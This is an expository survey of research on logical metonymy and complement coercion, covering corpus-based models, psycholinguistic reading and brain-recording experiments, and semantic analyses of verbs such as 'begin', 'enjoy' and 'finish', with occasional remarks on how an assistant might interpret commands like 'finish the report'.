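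For "begin the book", the model rates reading and writing as almost equally probable, with log probabilities of −15.49 and −15.52 (closer to zero is more probable). For "enjoy the book", it rates reading as clearly more probable, at −16.48 against −17.58. Other results are less convincing. For "begin the sandwich", the top result is "bite into", just ahead of "eat", because nothing in the model links verbs that describe much the same event. For "finish the room", the model produces 79 possible actions, beginning with decorating, wallpapering and cleaning.

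### How people rated the model's guesses

To test the ranking, Lapata and Lascarides chose 12 verbs, including "begin", "finish" and "start", and paired each with five nouns from the corpus. They divided the model's ranked interpretations of each pair into high, middle and low thirds and picked one at random from each third, which gave 180 paraphrases. For "Jean enjoyed the city", the paraphrases were that Jean enjoyed living in the city, coming to the city and cutting the city.

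Sixty native English speakers, none of them linguists, rated the paraphrases online, and each person saw half of them. They gave a reference paraphrase a number of their choice, then scored the others in proportion to it, so a paraphrase twice as good got twice the number. Lapata and Lascarides put the ratings on a common scale and averaged them.

The correlation between the average ratings and the model's log probabilities was .64, where 1 would be a perfect match. To estimate how much agreement to expect, Lapata and Lascarides compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone else in the same group. These correlations averaged .74 in the first group, where they ranged from .19 to .87, and .73 in the second. They treated .74 as the upper bound for the task, but this bound is rough because it measures how well a typical person predicts the group, and a good model could do better.

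A simpler model that left out the first verb, such as "begin" or "enjoy", and used only what people do with the object scored .42. The first verb therefore carries information about the missing action, as the difference between beginning and enjoying a book suggests.

The test was easier than the choice an assistant faces with "finish the report", because many of the low-probability guesses were absurd, such as enjoying cutting a city. A model can score well by separating these from the sensible ones, so the .64 is weak evidence of how well it chooses between two sensible actions. The model also made some clear mistakes, such as ranking "go to" high and "hear" low for "postpone the trial", when people preferred "hear".

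### Adding the subject

The first version of the model made no use of who performs the action, so it gave the same answer for a doctor who enjoyed a film and a director who did. Lapata and Lascarides added a term for the subject s:

P(e, o, s, v) ≈ P(e) · P(v | e) · P(s | e) · P(o | e)

P(s | e) is how often the action has this subject. Later researchers who used the model as a baseline sometimes left out the verb term, P(v | e), and ranked the actions by the other three terms.

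When the corpus model includes the subject, a pianist who begins a symphony is most likely to play it, and a composer is most likely to write it. A student who starts a book is probably reading it, and an author is probably writing it. For "finished the memo", the model's top interpretations are writing, typing and sending if the subject is a secretary, and drafting, sending and signing if the subject is a boss. The model allows sending, which Im and Lee's restriction excludes.

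Lapata and Lascarides tested this version on answers that the psychologist Brian McElree and colleagues had collected for a 2001 study. People had filled in the missing verb in 142 sentences. When the sentence had a teenager finishing the novel, 18 of 22 answers were "read". When it had a writer finishing the novel, the most common answer was "write", but only 13 of 28 people gave it. The model's probabilities correlated at .42 with how often people gave each verb, compared with .22 when the subject was left out. Lapata, Keller and Scheepers (2003) ran their own completion experiment in *Intra-sentential context effects on the interpretation of logical metonymy* and also found that the subject influences the interpretation.

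The .42 is much lower than the .64 from the rating test, although the model had more information. The tasks differed in that raters judged verbs the experimenters supplied, whereas the people in the 2001 study had to produce a verb themselves. An agent that receives "finish the report" is closer to the people in the 2001 study, since nobody gives it a list of actions to rate.

### A worked example with invented counts

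The following counts are invented. They come from an imaginary corpus with 1,000,000 verbs, and the only possible actions are writing, reading and reviewing.

| Invented count | write | read | review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All uses of the verb | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| After "finish" | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| With "report" as object | 400 | 300 | 80 |
| With "journalist" as subject | 200 | 20 | 2 |
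| With "auditor" as subject | 20 | 10 | 40 |

For "the journalist finished the report", the score for writing is:

- P(write) = 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.02
- P(finish | write) = 200 / 20,000 = 0.01
- P(journalist | write) = 200 / 20,000 = 0.01
- P(report | write) = 400 / 20,000 = 0.02

The product is 0.00000004, or 40 in a billion. The same calculation for the other actions and for the auditor gives these results, with each action's share of the total in brackets:

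| Subject | write | read | review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| journalist | 40 (86%) | 6 (13%) | 0.4 (1%) |
| auditor | 4 (27%) | 3 (20%) | 8 (53%) |

Changing the subject changes the best guess from writing to reviewing, although "finish the report" stays the same. The verb "finish" also affects the shares, because in the invented corpus it precedes 1% of the uses of "write" and "read" but only 0.5% of the uses of "review". If the calculation left out these percentages, reviewing would have a 70% share for the auditor.

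The auditor example calls for more caution than the journalist example. If the counts were accurate, an assistant that assumed the journalist was writing would be wrong about one time in seven, while its best guess about the auditor would be wrong almost half the time.

The subject of a command is only "you". A developer could substitute the user's profession, but the assistant will do the work, not the user. For example, an auditor who has just reviewed a report may want the assistant to write up the findings.

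### What the counts leave out

Lapata and Lascarides avoided the worst effect of unstated actions by replacing the last term. Their model can learn that people drink coffee from a sentence like "she drank her coffee", even if nobody writes that she began to drink it. But the simpler counts have a similar bias, because people write about what is worth mentioning. In the British National Corpus, "film" is the object of "make" 176 times, of "see" 89 times and of "watch" 65 times, although far more people watch films than make them. Routine steps in finishing a report, such as correcting the page numbers, probably appear in few texts.

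The model also doesn't account for the rest of the conversation. Lapata and Lascarides give the example "John finished three cigarettes", which means that he smoked them if it follows a question about why the room is full of smoke, but that he made them if it follows a question about who is making the cigarettes for a party. The model gives the same ranking in both cases. Lascarides and Copestake designed their rules for such cases, but somebody has to write down the relevant facts about the world, such as that goats don't read.

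The model also cannot detect whether a phrase is missing an action. It ranks "obstruct" as the most likely action for "begin the highway", a phrase most speakers would reject. It supplies an action for "enjoy the marriage", where the noun already names an event. It would do the same for "start the database", even when the command is already complete.

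## Reading experiments on how people recover the action, 2001 to 2017

Lapata and Lascarides's corpus model supplied an action for every phrase, including phrases that were already complete. People seem to treat complete and incomplete phrases differently, at least in how fast they read them. From 2001 on, psychologists timed people reading sentences such as "the author was starting the book" and repeatedly found a delay, often of about a twentieth of a second. Some took the delay to be the time that type coercion takes. Others suspected that readers slowed down because "book" is less expected after "starting the" than after "reading the".

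### Slower reading after "starting the book"

In 2001, Brian McElree and colleagues used self-paced reading, in which a person presses a key to reveal each new word and a computer records the time between presses. *Mismatching Meanings in Brain and Behavior* (Pylkkänen, 2008) gives three versions of one of their sentences, in which an author was starting, writing or reading the book in his house. Readers were slowest with "starting", slower even than with "reading", which people associate with authors less strongly than "writing". A poor match between subject and verb therefore doesn't explain the delay.

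In *Coercion in sentence processing*, Traxler, Pickering and McElree (2002) tested whether "started the puzzle" is slow to read because "start" is a hard verb, or because readers expect a second verb after it, as in "started reading". They compared sentences in which a boy started or saw either a puzzle or a fight. Readers took longest over "started the puzzle". "Started the fight" has the same verb and grammar but leaves no action out, because a fight is already an event. If the verb or the grammar had caused the delay, "started the fight" would have been just as slow.

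In the self-paced version, the delay appeared on the word after "puzzle". Traxler and colleagues also used an eye tracker, which separates the time a reader spends on a word before first looking away (first-pass time) from the time spent rereading it (second-pass time). The delay appeared in second-pass and total time, so readers apparently got past "puzzle" and then went back to it. In another of their experiments, 36 people read phrases like "began the book" and "wrote the book", and again spent longer in total on the verb and noun when the phrase left out the action.

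### Where the extra time goes

Frisson and McElree (2008), in *Complement Coercion Is Not Modulated by Competition*, break the reader's work into three steps:

1. The reader tries to combine "book" with "began", and the mismatch blocks the attempt.
2. The reader infers a plausible event from the words and the context.
3. The reader rebuilds the meaning of the phrase around that event, so that "began the book" becomes "began reading the book".

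They think only the rebuilding takes noticeable time. Part of their evidence that the mismatch doesn't cause the delay comes from an experiment with ordinary metonymy. People read "the gentleman read Dickens" as easily as "the gentleman met Dickens", even though they had to take "Dickens" to mean his books. "The gentleman started Dickens" was harder to read than either. So shifting a word's meaning doesn't by itself slow reading, but turning a thing into an event seems to.

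If readers slow down because they have to find the action, an earlier sentence that supplies it should remove the delay. Traxler, McElree and colleagues (2005) tested this with four eye-movement experiments in *Context effects in coercion*. One text began, "The contractor had been building in the suburbs", and went on to say that he "began a condominium" that spring. Readers still slowed down. With nouns that people more readily think of in this context, such as "house", the delay shrank but didn't go away.

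The difficulty almost disappeared when the context described the whole event. After a sentence in which a student read a book, readers had little trouble with "before he started the book". Frisson and McElree conclude that readers who already have the complete event in mind can reuse it instead of constructing it again. That is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the text with that context also repeats the word "book", and repeated words are easier to read anyway.

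Another possibility was that readers lose time choosing between several actions. Frisson and McElree tested this by comparing phrases that suggest one obvious action with phrases that suggest several. They first asked 47 people to fill in the missing verb in 120 sentences. For "the student finished the essay", 92% of the answers were "writing". For "the director started the script", 35% were "writing", 26% "reading" and 17% "directing", and a few people suggested filming, drafting or analyzing it.

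They built 32 sets of sentences from these answers. In the strongly constrained half (e.g. "the teenager began the novel"), the most common action accounted for 90% of the answers on average. In the weakly constrained half (e.g. "the waitress started the coffee"), it accounted for 45%, and people gave nearly eight different interpretations per sentence. Each sentence had a control with an ordinary verb, such as "read the novel" or "served the coffee". Forty students then read the sentences while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements.

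When the action was missing, total reading time on the noun was 53 milliseconds longer in the strongly constrained sentences and 51 milliseconds longer in the weakly constrained ones. The number of candidate actions didn't predict the delay for individual sentences either. This is decent evidence against a large effect of competition, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The delay was an estimated 2 milliseconds or so shorter in the weakly constrained sentences, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 52 milliseconds shorter to 47 longer, so competition could still have added almost as much time as the whole delay.

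### Brain recordings

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures, millisecond by millisecond, the magnetic fields that nerve cells produce. Pylkkänen and McElree (2007), in *An MEG Study of Silent Meaning*, used it to compare sentences in which an author "began", "wrote" or "disgusted" a book. Because "disgusted the book" makes no sense, they could separate the response to the missing action in "began the book" from the response to nonsense.

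"Began the book" produced extra activity towards the front of the brain about 350 to 450 milliseconds after the noun appeared. The nonsense sentences instead raised activity in the left temporal lobe, slightly earlier. This difference suggests that a missing action is not just another oddity for readers to detect.

Accounts of the earlier response differ. According to Frisson and McElree, "began" produced no more of the left temporal activity than "wrote" did. Delogu, Crocker and Drenhaus, whose own experiments came ten years later, describe a graded pattern, with the most activity for nonsense, the least for "wrote" and an intermediate amount for "began". One would expect a graded pattern if this activity reflects how predictable the noun is.

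The frontal activity was also less specific than it first looked. Participants had to judge whether each sentence was well formed, and *The Anterior Midline Field* took up the question of whether the activity might have come from making that decision. Pylkkänen describes an experiment that replaced the judgements with comprehension questions and used phrases such as "the critic judged the magazine continuable". It found extra activity in an overlapping area, about 250 milliseconds later than before. But "the student sneezed for an hour" also produced activity in a similar area, even though it leaves out no action and the reader only has to turn one sneeze into many, as with Moens and Steedman's hiccups. The area seems to respond to several kinds of repair, and researchers also link it to tasks that don't involve language, such as working out what other people think.

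### Surprisal

Most of these experiments compared "began the book" with a phrase that named the most likely action, such as "read the book". Readers can predict "book" much better after "read" than after "began", because people read only certain things but can begin almost anything. This difference exists whether or not any coercion takes place.

Surprisal puts a number on this. It is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

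surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal theory holds that the effort of reading a word is proportional to its surprisal, which rises by one bit each time the word's probability halves. Suppose "book" comes next in one of every 8 sentences that start "John read the" and one of every 128 that start "John began the". Its surprisal is 3 bits after "read" and 7 bits after "began", since 8 is 2³ and 128 is 2⁷.

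Delogu, Crocker and Drenhaus (2017), in *Teasing apart coercion and surprisal*, point out that the nouns in the 2002 experiments were more predictable after some verbs than others. When people guessed the next word, they produced the noun used in the experiments 3% of the time after verbs like "began" and 19% after verbs like "wrote". Traxler and colleagues had thought both figures too low to matter. But these percentages correspond to about 5.1 and 2.4 bits of surprisal, and an earlier study by Smith and Levy had found that reading times follow the logarithm of a word's probability, even for very unlikely words.

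Delogu and colleagues therefore added a control verb, "bought", after which the noun is as hard to predict as it is after "began". "Bought" doesn't require the reader to supply a missing action, since a person can buy a book without doing anything else to it. They worked in German and estimated the noun's probability after each verb from counts of web pages.

| Sentence | Missing action? | Average surprisal of the noun | Roughly equivalent to |
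|---|---|---:|---:|
| Peter began the book | yes | 11.9 bits | 1 in 3,800 |
| Peter bought the book | no | 11.5 bits | 1 in 2,900 |
| Peter read the book | no | 6.7 bits | 1 in 100 |

If type coercion takes time of its own, people should read sentences with "began" more slowly than sentences with "bought". If only predictability (surprisal) matters, the two should be equally slow. An eye tracker followed 48 people as they read 48 sentences each, and the results differed between parts of the sentence. Reading times on the words after the noun fit the surprisal account. Readers took about 132 milliseconds longer to get past these words after "began" than after "read", and about 105 milliseconds longer after "bought" than after "read", with no reliable difference between "began" and "bought". Total reading time on the verb showed the same pattern.

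Total reading time on the noun favoured the coercion account. Readers spent an estimated 49 milliseconds longer on "book" after "began" than after "bought", and there was no reliable difference between "bought" and "read", although surprisal theory predicts one. When Delogu and colleagues added each noun's surprisal to the statistical model, the effect of the verb became marginal (p = .072), which leaves open whether coercion adds reading time beyond the effect of surprisal.

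Delogu and colleagues then recorded the electrical activity of 24 other people's brains. Less expected words usually produce a larger N400, a negative voltage about 400 milliseconds after the word. Nouns after "began" and "bought" both produced a larger N400 than nouns after "read", with no sign of a difference between "began" and "bought". They also looked for a later response specific to coercion, which another laboratory had reported, but didn't find it.

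This is the strongest result for surprisal, but two features of the experiment weaken it as a test of "begin the book". First, the words appeared one at a time, so participants couldn't reread, and most of the earlier delays had appeared during rereading. Second, only seven of the 24 verb sets contained "began". Others had verbs such as "enjoyed", "mastered" and "preferred", and someone can prefer a necklace without doing anything to it. If some of these verbs don't require readers to supply a missing action, as later comparisons of verb classes suggest, averaging over all of them would hide an effect of the verbs that do.

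Some evidence from before 2017 also supports the other side. Frisson and McElree cite a comparison in which the delay persisted even though the words of the metonymy tended to occur together more often than those of the control. But that comparison measured how closely words are associated in texts in general, rather than how likely one is to come next. The 2002 comparison with "saw the puzzle" is stronger evidence, because objects are about as hard to predict after "saw" as after "bought". Delogu and colleagues accept that the late delay found there fits their marginal effect.

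The two explanations also overlap. Readers who know that "begin" normally goes with an event will expect an event noun, which makes "book" less probable. A type clash could therefore slow readers by raising the surprisal of the noun, without a separate repair step. Reading times alone can't easily show whether this happens or whether readers track only how often words follow each other. Delogu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't explain how a reader gets from "began the book" to "began reading the book" or "began writing the book".

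### Words as cues to familiar events

Alessandra Zarcone and colleagues proposed, in *Inferring Covert Events in Logical Metonymies* (Zarcone, Padó and Lenci, 2012), that readers infer the missing action from what they know about typical events. People know from experience that washing hair involves shampoo and a sink, and that washing a car happens outdoors and involves a hose. Nouns and verbs bring such scenes to mind, and each new word narrows them down. Zarcone calls this the words-as-cues hypothesis.

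Zarcone and colleagues' account borrows from both sides of the earlier dispute about the lexicon. As in Pustejovsky's theory, a noun leads directly to events, but these aren't limited to a fixed list of two. "Car" can bring up driving, washing, refuelling and leasing, and a reader who has never come across an activity won't think of it. As in the pragmatic accounts, readers draw on their knowledge of the world. Those accounts describe a separate inference after the words have been understood, whereas Zarcone and colleagues think readers use this knowledge from the moment a word appears.

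To find typical events, researchers asked 20 people what is usually done to 50 objects, then asked ten others who usually does it. This produced pairs such as a baker who spreads icing and a child who eats it. In a 2011 self-paced reading study, the sentences ended with the action, as German grammar requires, as in "the baker began the icing to spread". People read "spread" faster when the subject was the baker than when it was the child, because the subject and object together had prepared them for it.

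That sentence isn't a logical metonymy because it includes the action, but the sentences in the 2012 experiment omitted it. Thirty-six students read "the baker started with the icing" or "the child started with the icing", pressed a key, and then saw a word such as "SPREAD". They had to decide as fast as possible whether the word had been in the sentence. For these sentences the correct answer was always no, but a reader who had already thought of spreading should find "SPREAD" harder to reject.

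When the word appeared after a pause of 100 milliseconds, people took 1,026 milliseconds to reject the typical action and 969 to reject the less typical one, a difference of 57. With a pause of 900 milliseconds, the difference was 12. The overall effect of typicality was reliable, but the evidence that it shrank with the longer pause was borderline. Zarcone and colleagues took the early effect as a sign that the action comes to mind quickly and without deliberation.

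The experiment supports Zarcone and colleagues on where the action comes from, since some of the actions, such as delivering a pizza or peeling an apple, are neither what the thing is for nor how it comes into being. It is weaker evidence about type coercion, because "baker" and "icing" might bring spreading to mind in any sentence, including one that already has an action. Zarcone and colleagues predicted this. On their account, "the man rolled a cigarette" should call up smoking as much as "the man enjoyed a cigarette" does, although only the second leaves an action out. A slow rejection of "SPREAD" therefore shows that the reader has thought of spreading, but not that the reader has understood the baker to have started spreading the icing.

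### Reading times at the verb

In English, "began" comes before "the book", so experimenters had measured reading times at the noun or after it. In German, the verb can come after the object. Zarcone, McRae and colleagues (2017), in *Complement Coercion*, used German sentences such as (word for word) "The birthday boy has with the presents at once started". All versions of a sentence had the same verb at the end of the main clause and differed only in the object, which was either a thing or an event and either typical for the subject or not.

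Forty-eight students read the sentences word by word. The table shows how long they took on average over the verb ("started" in this example).

| Object | Event | Thing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typical for a birthday boy | party: 736 ms | presents: 819 ms |
| Not typical | shift at work: 806 ms | soup: 802 ms |

With typical objects, readers took 83 milliseconds longer on the thing than on the event, but with untypical ones there was no such delay. If the clash of types alone caused the delay, it would appear in both rows, since soup clashes with "started" as much as presents do. Zarcone and colleagues explain the pattern by expectation. A birthday boy and a party make "started" a likely verb, while a birthday boy and presents suggest "opened". A birthday boy and a shift at work don't strongly suggest any verb, so readers are no faster when the object is an event.

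The statistics are weaker than the table suggests. The study had only 20 sets of sentences, partly because there are few aspectual verbs, and the interaction just missed the usual threshold (p = .054). On the next word, readers were slower after things than after events, and slower after untypical objects than after typical ones, with no reliable interaction between the two effects. Someone who believes that the clash always slows reading by a fixed amount could say that in the untypical sentences the slowdown merely came one word late.

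In a follow-up, 22 people completed the same sentences with the final verb removed. They supplied an aspectual verb 79% of the time when the object was an event and about a third of the time when it was a thing, and typicality hardly mattered. People evidently do use the object's type when they have time to think. But the exact verb from the experiment was also more predictable after "party" than after "presents" (11% of completions against 5%), so surprisal could explain much of the 83-millisecond difference. The German word order made the measurement neater but didn't separate the clash from its effect on prediction.

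### Effort and the intended action

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that people read "began the book" more slowly than "read the book", and that the subject and the earlier text affect which action comes to mind. The open question is whether the clash between verb and noun still slows reading when predictability is equal. One contributor to the *Metonymy2011 Proceedings* argued that longer reading times are not evidence for coercion inside the lexicon, because a pragmatic inference would also take time.

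Even an agreed answer would not tell a person who gives instructions whether the reader understood what to do. Reading time measures effort, and a reader can put in the same effort and arrive at the wrong action. In Frisson and McElree's results, people agreed on what the student did to the essay and disagreed on what the director did to the script, yet both kinds of sentence produced the same delay. If the writer meant that the director had started directing the script, only 17% of the people who filled in the blank would have been right, and eye tracking would not have shown which readers were wrong.

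Readers may not settle on an action at all. Pylkkänen suggests that they may take "the boy started the book" to mean only that he started some activity with it, which would explain why the number of candidate actions made no difference. Frisson and McElree's explanation is that readers do find an action, but with little effort. Their data fit either view. Their attention-check questions don't help much, because a reader can answer "Did the newborn enjoy the milk?" without having thought about drinking. The workshop proceedings also describe experiments in which context gave people false memories of such sentences over time, so some of what people report afterwards may not have been part of their first understanding.

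Naming the action may be a different task from reading a sentence that leaves it out. Frisson and McElree mention a 2006 study by Martin and Cheng in which people had to produce a verb for a noun, and the strength of the most common association did affect their performance. Somebody who has to carry out "finish the report" is in a similar position, because they too must decide on an action. The reading experiments also had no writer who wanted something done, so there was no intended action to compare with the reader's interpretation.

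## Whether "begin" and "start" always leave an action out, 2012 to 2025

Most of the reading experiments put "begin the book" and "enjoy the book" in the same group and averaged the results. In 2012 Argyro Katsika and colleagues argued that the two phrases work differently. In 2016 Maria Piñango and Ashwini Deo argued that even "begin" doesn't always need an event. If they are right, some sentences with "begin" or "start" have no missing action, and a listener who supplies one misunderstands the sentence.

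### "Enjoy" compared with "begin"

Katsika and colleagues based their argument on what the verbs mean. "Begin" refers to the first part of an event, so it requires an event. "Enjoy" describes a feeling and its target, which can be a thing, an event or a state of affairs. People can usually expand "enjoyed the book" to "enjoyed reading the book", but on this view they infer the reading from the situation, not because the verb requires it. In *Verbal Effect on the Processing of Complement Coercion*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a lady who enjoyed an extra lipstick, which can be true even if she never used it. The example isn't quite conclusive, because she may have enjoyed having it, and "have" is the hidden verb that Fodor and Lepore proposed for "want".

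Katsika and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they read that Alexandra loved to read novels, and then that she was "completing", "enjoying" or "shelving" a sci-fi book. People read more slowly with aspectual verbs such as "completing" than with verbs such as "shelving", which leave no action out. Verbs such as "enjoying" did not slow them down in the same comparison.

Katsika and colleagues didn't check whether "book" was equally predictable after each kind of verb, so surprisal could explain the difference. Many of their control verbs, such as "shelve" and "peruse", are also rare, which could have slowed reading of the control sentences and hidden a real slowdown for "enjoy". Lai and colleagues found the same pattern in 2017 with self-paced reading, but their controls were verbs like "love", which describes a feeling just as "enjoy" does. Their comparison would have missed any slowdown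 the two verbs share.

### The same question in Mandarin

Some linguists had claimed that Mandarin has no complement coercion, because "Zhangsan began a book" sounds unnatural without a verb such as "read". *Processing of Complement Coercion With Aspectual Verbs in Mandarin Chinese* (Xue, Liu and Politzer-Ahles, 2021) tested this with 61 native speakers and 32 sets of sentences. In one set, a customer looked at an ID card before starting, filling in or checking a questionnaire. Other speakers had rated the sentences with aspectual verbs, such as "start", 4.06 out of 6 on average, which made them acceptable but less so than those with the other two kinds of verb (4.77 and 4.52). The table shows the average reading times in milliseconds.

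| Verb | Noun ("this questionnaire") | Next phrase | Phrase after that |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aspectual ("start") | 444 | 461 | 429 |
| Usual action ("fill in") | 423 | 419 | 404 |
| Less usual action ("check") | 426 | 428 | 406 |

The differences on the noun were not reliable. On the next two phrases, readers were clearly slower after "start" than after "fill in", and the comparison with "check" was borderline (p = .050 and .051). Mandarin readers therefore seem to slow down much as English readers do, but the cause is less clear. When people guessed the noun, they were right 6% of the time after aspectual verbs, 39% after verbs like "fill in" and 15% after verbs like "check". Xue and colleagues included these figures in their statistical model, but nobody had guessed the noun for many of the aspectual sentences, so there was little variation for estimating the effect of predictability.

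The 2024 study by Xue and colleagues dealt with this problem and tested Katsika's contrast directly. It used 63 sets of sentences in which the noun was about equally predictable after aspectual verbs (7%) and after verbs of feeling (8%), and 55 people read them without any introductory context. Reading times on the phrase after the noun averaged 474 milliseconds for aspectual verbs, 449 for verbs of feeling and 439 for ordinary verbs such as "write". The 25-millisecond difference between aspectual verbs and verbs of feeling was reliable, but the 10-millisecond difference between verbs of feeling and ordinary verbs was not. *Expressions with Aspectual Verbs Elicit Slower Reading Times* (Ma, Buccola and colleagues, 2023), an eye-tracking study in Mandarin, also found slower reading with aspectual verbs than with psychological verbs.

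This is good evidence that the two classes of verb differ, and predictability doesn't explain the difference. It is weaker evidence about "begin" and "enjoy" in particular. Only 18 of the 63 sets used "enjoy", and the others used verbs such as "endure" and "detest", which, like "prefer", don't require an action. "Begin" or "start" appeared in only nine sets, while "finish", "end" and "stop" appeared in 47. The results also bear on the earlier experiments, whose delays may have come entirely from aspectual verbs, as Lowder and Gordon (2016) note in *Eye tracking and corpus based analyses of syntax semantics interactions*.

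### Parts in order

Piñango and Deo drew attention to sentences like "A fountain begins the trail", "A prayer began the banquet", "Midnight ends the day" and "'A' begins the alphabet". In these sentences the subject names the first or last part of something, and nobody begins doing anything to the trail or the alphabet.

They proposed that an aspectual verb requires an object whose parts can be put in order along a single dimension, such as space, time or the order of a text. They called such an object a structured individual. Events qualify, but so do trails and alphabets, so the verb can take a thing without any clash of types. Grano and Rhodes (2016), in *Severing the external argument from the aspectual verb*, set out their entry for "begin", shown here in slightly simplified notation:

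begin = λx λy : struct-ind_f(x) . ∃f′ [ f′(y) <_small-init f(x) ]

Here x is the object, y is the subject, and f is a function, supplied by the context, that places the object on a dimension. The part before the full stop is a condition for the sentence to make sense. It requires that if one part of the object contains another, its stretch of the dimension must contain the other's. The rest makes the sentence true if some function f′, which may be the same as f, places the subject on a small initial part of the object's stretch.

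For "This famous perch begins the Appalachian Trail", the entry works as follows:

1. The context supplies a function from a thing to the space it occupies.
2. The trail meets the condition, because a section of the trail occupies part of the route.
3. The sentence is true if the space occupied by the perch is a small first part of the space occupied by the trail.

To interpret "John began the book", Piñango and Deo need functions that go from a participant to an event, the reverse of the usual approach, which starts with an event, such as a reading, and asks who or what takes part in it. One function takes the book and returns the smallest event that is done to it at the relevant time. Another takes John and returns the smallest event that he carries out. The sentence is true if John's event is a small first part of the book's event. If the book is being read, for example, John has read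 its first pages or so.

The same sentence has a second reading on which John does nothing to the book. Radaelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Context Effects on the Interpretation of Complement Coercion* that the dimension is then the order of the text, and "John" stands for something John wrote, such as the first chapter. The editor of a collection of essays could mean this by "John begins the book and Priya ends it". The author stands for the work, which is an ordinary metonymy, but no action is missing.

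Grano and Rhodes distinguish the two kinds of sentence by whether they can be rephrased using "with". "A fountain begins the trail" can become "The trail begins with a fountain", but "John began the book", meaning that he began reading it, can't become "The book began with John". They explain this difference by treating John as an agent, introduced by a separate part of the sentence's structure. Part of their evidence is that "Begin the book!" is a normal command.

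That evidence limits what the theory changes for instructions. A command is addressed to someone who can act, so its subject can't be read as merely the first part of the object. Piñango and Deo explain differently why the sentence involves an event, but the listener still needs an event to interpret the command.

Piñango and Deo's theory also suggests a different cause for the reading delay, which is that readers have to choose a dimension. This would fit Frisson and McElree's finding that extra candidate actions didn't add to the delay, since reading a script and directing it both belong to the dimension of events. It fits less easily with the finding that "started the fight" causes no delay, because "start" has the same range of dimensions there. Piñango and Deo could reply that "fight" leaves only one sensible choice. But then their account and the type-clash account both predict that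 nouns for things will be read more slowly after "start" than nouns for events, so this comparison can't show which account is right.

### What "finish" requires

Piñango and Deo gave the aspectual verbs a common analysis. Spalek and Sæbø (2019), in *To Finish in German and Mainland Scandinavian*, argue that "finish" needs separate treatment. It is much more flexible than "begin". If Jennifer has been grooming her horse, a writer can say that she "finished her horse", but not that her father "began Goliath" when he starts grooming his. "He finished the shirt and unplugged the iron" is fine, but "began the nightgown" is hard to understand as ironing. The action left out after "begin" or "start" mostly has to be making or consuming the object, unless the speaker adds "on", as in "began on the nightgown".

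Unlike "begin" and "start", "finish" requires an action with a natural end. Such an action is an accomplishment if it also takes time. "Kent stopped shoveling snow" means only that he broke off, but "Kent finished shoveling snow" suggests that he had a certain amount to clear. "Kent finished snow", with "shoveling" left out, doesn't work because "snow" sets no limit on the amount, so the action has no natural end.

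The action must also use up, complete or otherwise deal with the object bit by bit. Building or cleaning a house does this, but selling one doesn't, since nobody sells a house room by room. "She should finish the house before the surgery" therefore can't mean that she should finish selling it, even though "finish selling the house" is good English. A butcher can "finish the stock" by selling it, however, because stock is a collection and each sale removes part of it.

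These requirements allow "finish the report" to mean finish writing, reading or proofreading it, since all three are done section by section. Like the earlier rules, they exclude emailing it to a client, but here the reason is that the whole file is sent at once. "Finish the invoices" should still be able to mean finish sending them, because invoices can be sent one at a time.

The bit-by-bit requirement is hard to apply in some cases. For example, half the work of making a gratin doesn't produce half a gratin. Spalek and Sæbø suggest that in such cases the degree to which the ingredients have become a gratin increases, but they leave the details for later work. Revising a draft raises the same difficulty when each revision improves the whole draft a little.

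"Finish" can mean doing all of something, not just the last part. If a novel is "so short you could finish it in just a few hours", those hours cover the whole reading. Likewise, a person told to finish a report by noon may have to write all of it.

Spalek and Sæbø also found a problem in Piñango and Deo's definition that matters for anyone carrying out a request. Suppose somebody asks whether you have finished the room, meaning the vacuuming, and you have only dusted it. The answer should be no, but under the definition, you could truthfully say yes, because its function returns whatever event the room actually went through. The context therefore has to determine which action counts.

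German speakers often avoid the problem by naming the action. German has no verb as flexible as "finish", so "as soon as you finish the window" becomes, roughly, "as soon as you have the window finished-cleaned". They can also say "finished with the window", which leaves the action unstated, as in English.

### Setting a thing running or bringing it into existence

In "Start the engine", "start" means to set something going, and the sentence has no covert event. This causative reading doesn't fit any of the patterns above, because the driver isn't the first part of the engine and doesn't work through it bit by bit.

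Many English verbs can describe a change with or without naming who or what caused it. Grano and Rhodes give the example of "The window broke" and "John broke the window", and they extend the analysis to "The war began" and "The general began the war". "The engine started" and "The driver started the engine" form a similar pair.

"Start the engine" doesn't leave out an action by the driver. Running is what the engine does, and it is part of what "start" means when said of a machine, so the listener doesn't have to choose between actions such as reading and writing. Xue and colleagues (2021) used a related test to select aspectual verbs. A customer who starts a questionnaire must also be the one who fills it in, and can't start it in the morning but leave the filling in until the afternoon. A driver, by contrast, can start an engine at eight and leave it running all day.

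"Start a company" is also causative, although nothing mechanical happens. In Elazar and colleagues' example, "started" means "founded". Someone who started a company must have brought one into existence, however small. "Start a house" has similar wording but leaves out an action, building, so someone who started a house and gave up may have left only a hole in the ground.

Two checks usually separate the readings. The first is whether "started doing something to it", with the subject as the one doing it, can replace "started it". The second is whether "it started", with the original subject dropped, still describes the same occurrence.

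| Sentence | "Started doing something to it" | "It started" | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student started the book | yes, reading it | no | aspectual |
| The driver started the engine | no | yes | causative |
| Ana started a company | no | yes | causative |
| The mechanic started the car | yes, repairing it | yes | either |

"The book started" is a possible sentence, but it describes how the text opens, not what the student did. The paraphrase also has to keep the original meaning. "The driver started doing something to the engine" probably means that the driver was tinkering with it, and the engine may never have run.

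The checks identify which readings a sentence allows, but not which one the speaker intended. A mechanic with a row of cars to repair may start the red one by taking off a wheel, while a customer who asks someone to start the same car probably wants the engine running. "Start the database" also passes both checks, so a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether it leaves out an action.

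## Programs that guess the missing action, up to 2020

A program that carries out instructions has to notice when an action is missing and then work out which one. Between 2010 and 2020, computational linguists mostly built separate programs for these two jobs. Noticing that an action was missing looked nearly solved in 2010, though on an easy test, while working out which one remained hard. In 2020 the better programs could often tell a typical action from a less typical one, but they were poor at predicting which actions people would name.

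### Detecting coercion without naming the action

In SemEval, a series of shared tasks, organisers publish labelled sentences and invite research teams to submit programs that reproduce the labels. In *SemEval-2010 Task 7*, Pustejovsky, Rumshisky and colleagues (2010) asked for programs that could tell type coercion from ordinary combination, which they called selection. "Deny" requires a proposition, something that can be true or false, so "denied the statement" is selection. "Denied the attack" is coercion because the reader has to turn an event into the claim that it happened.

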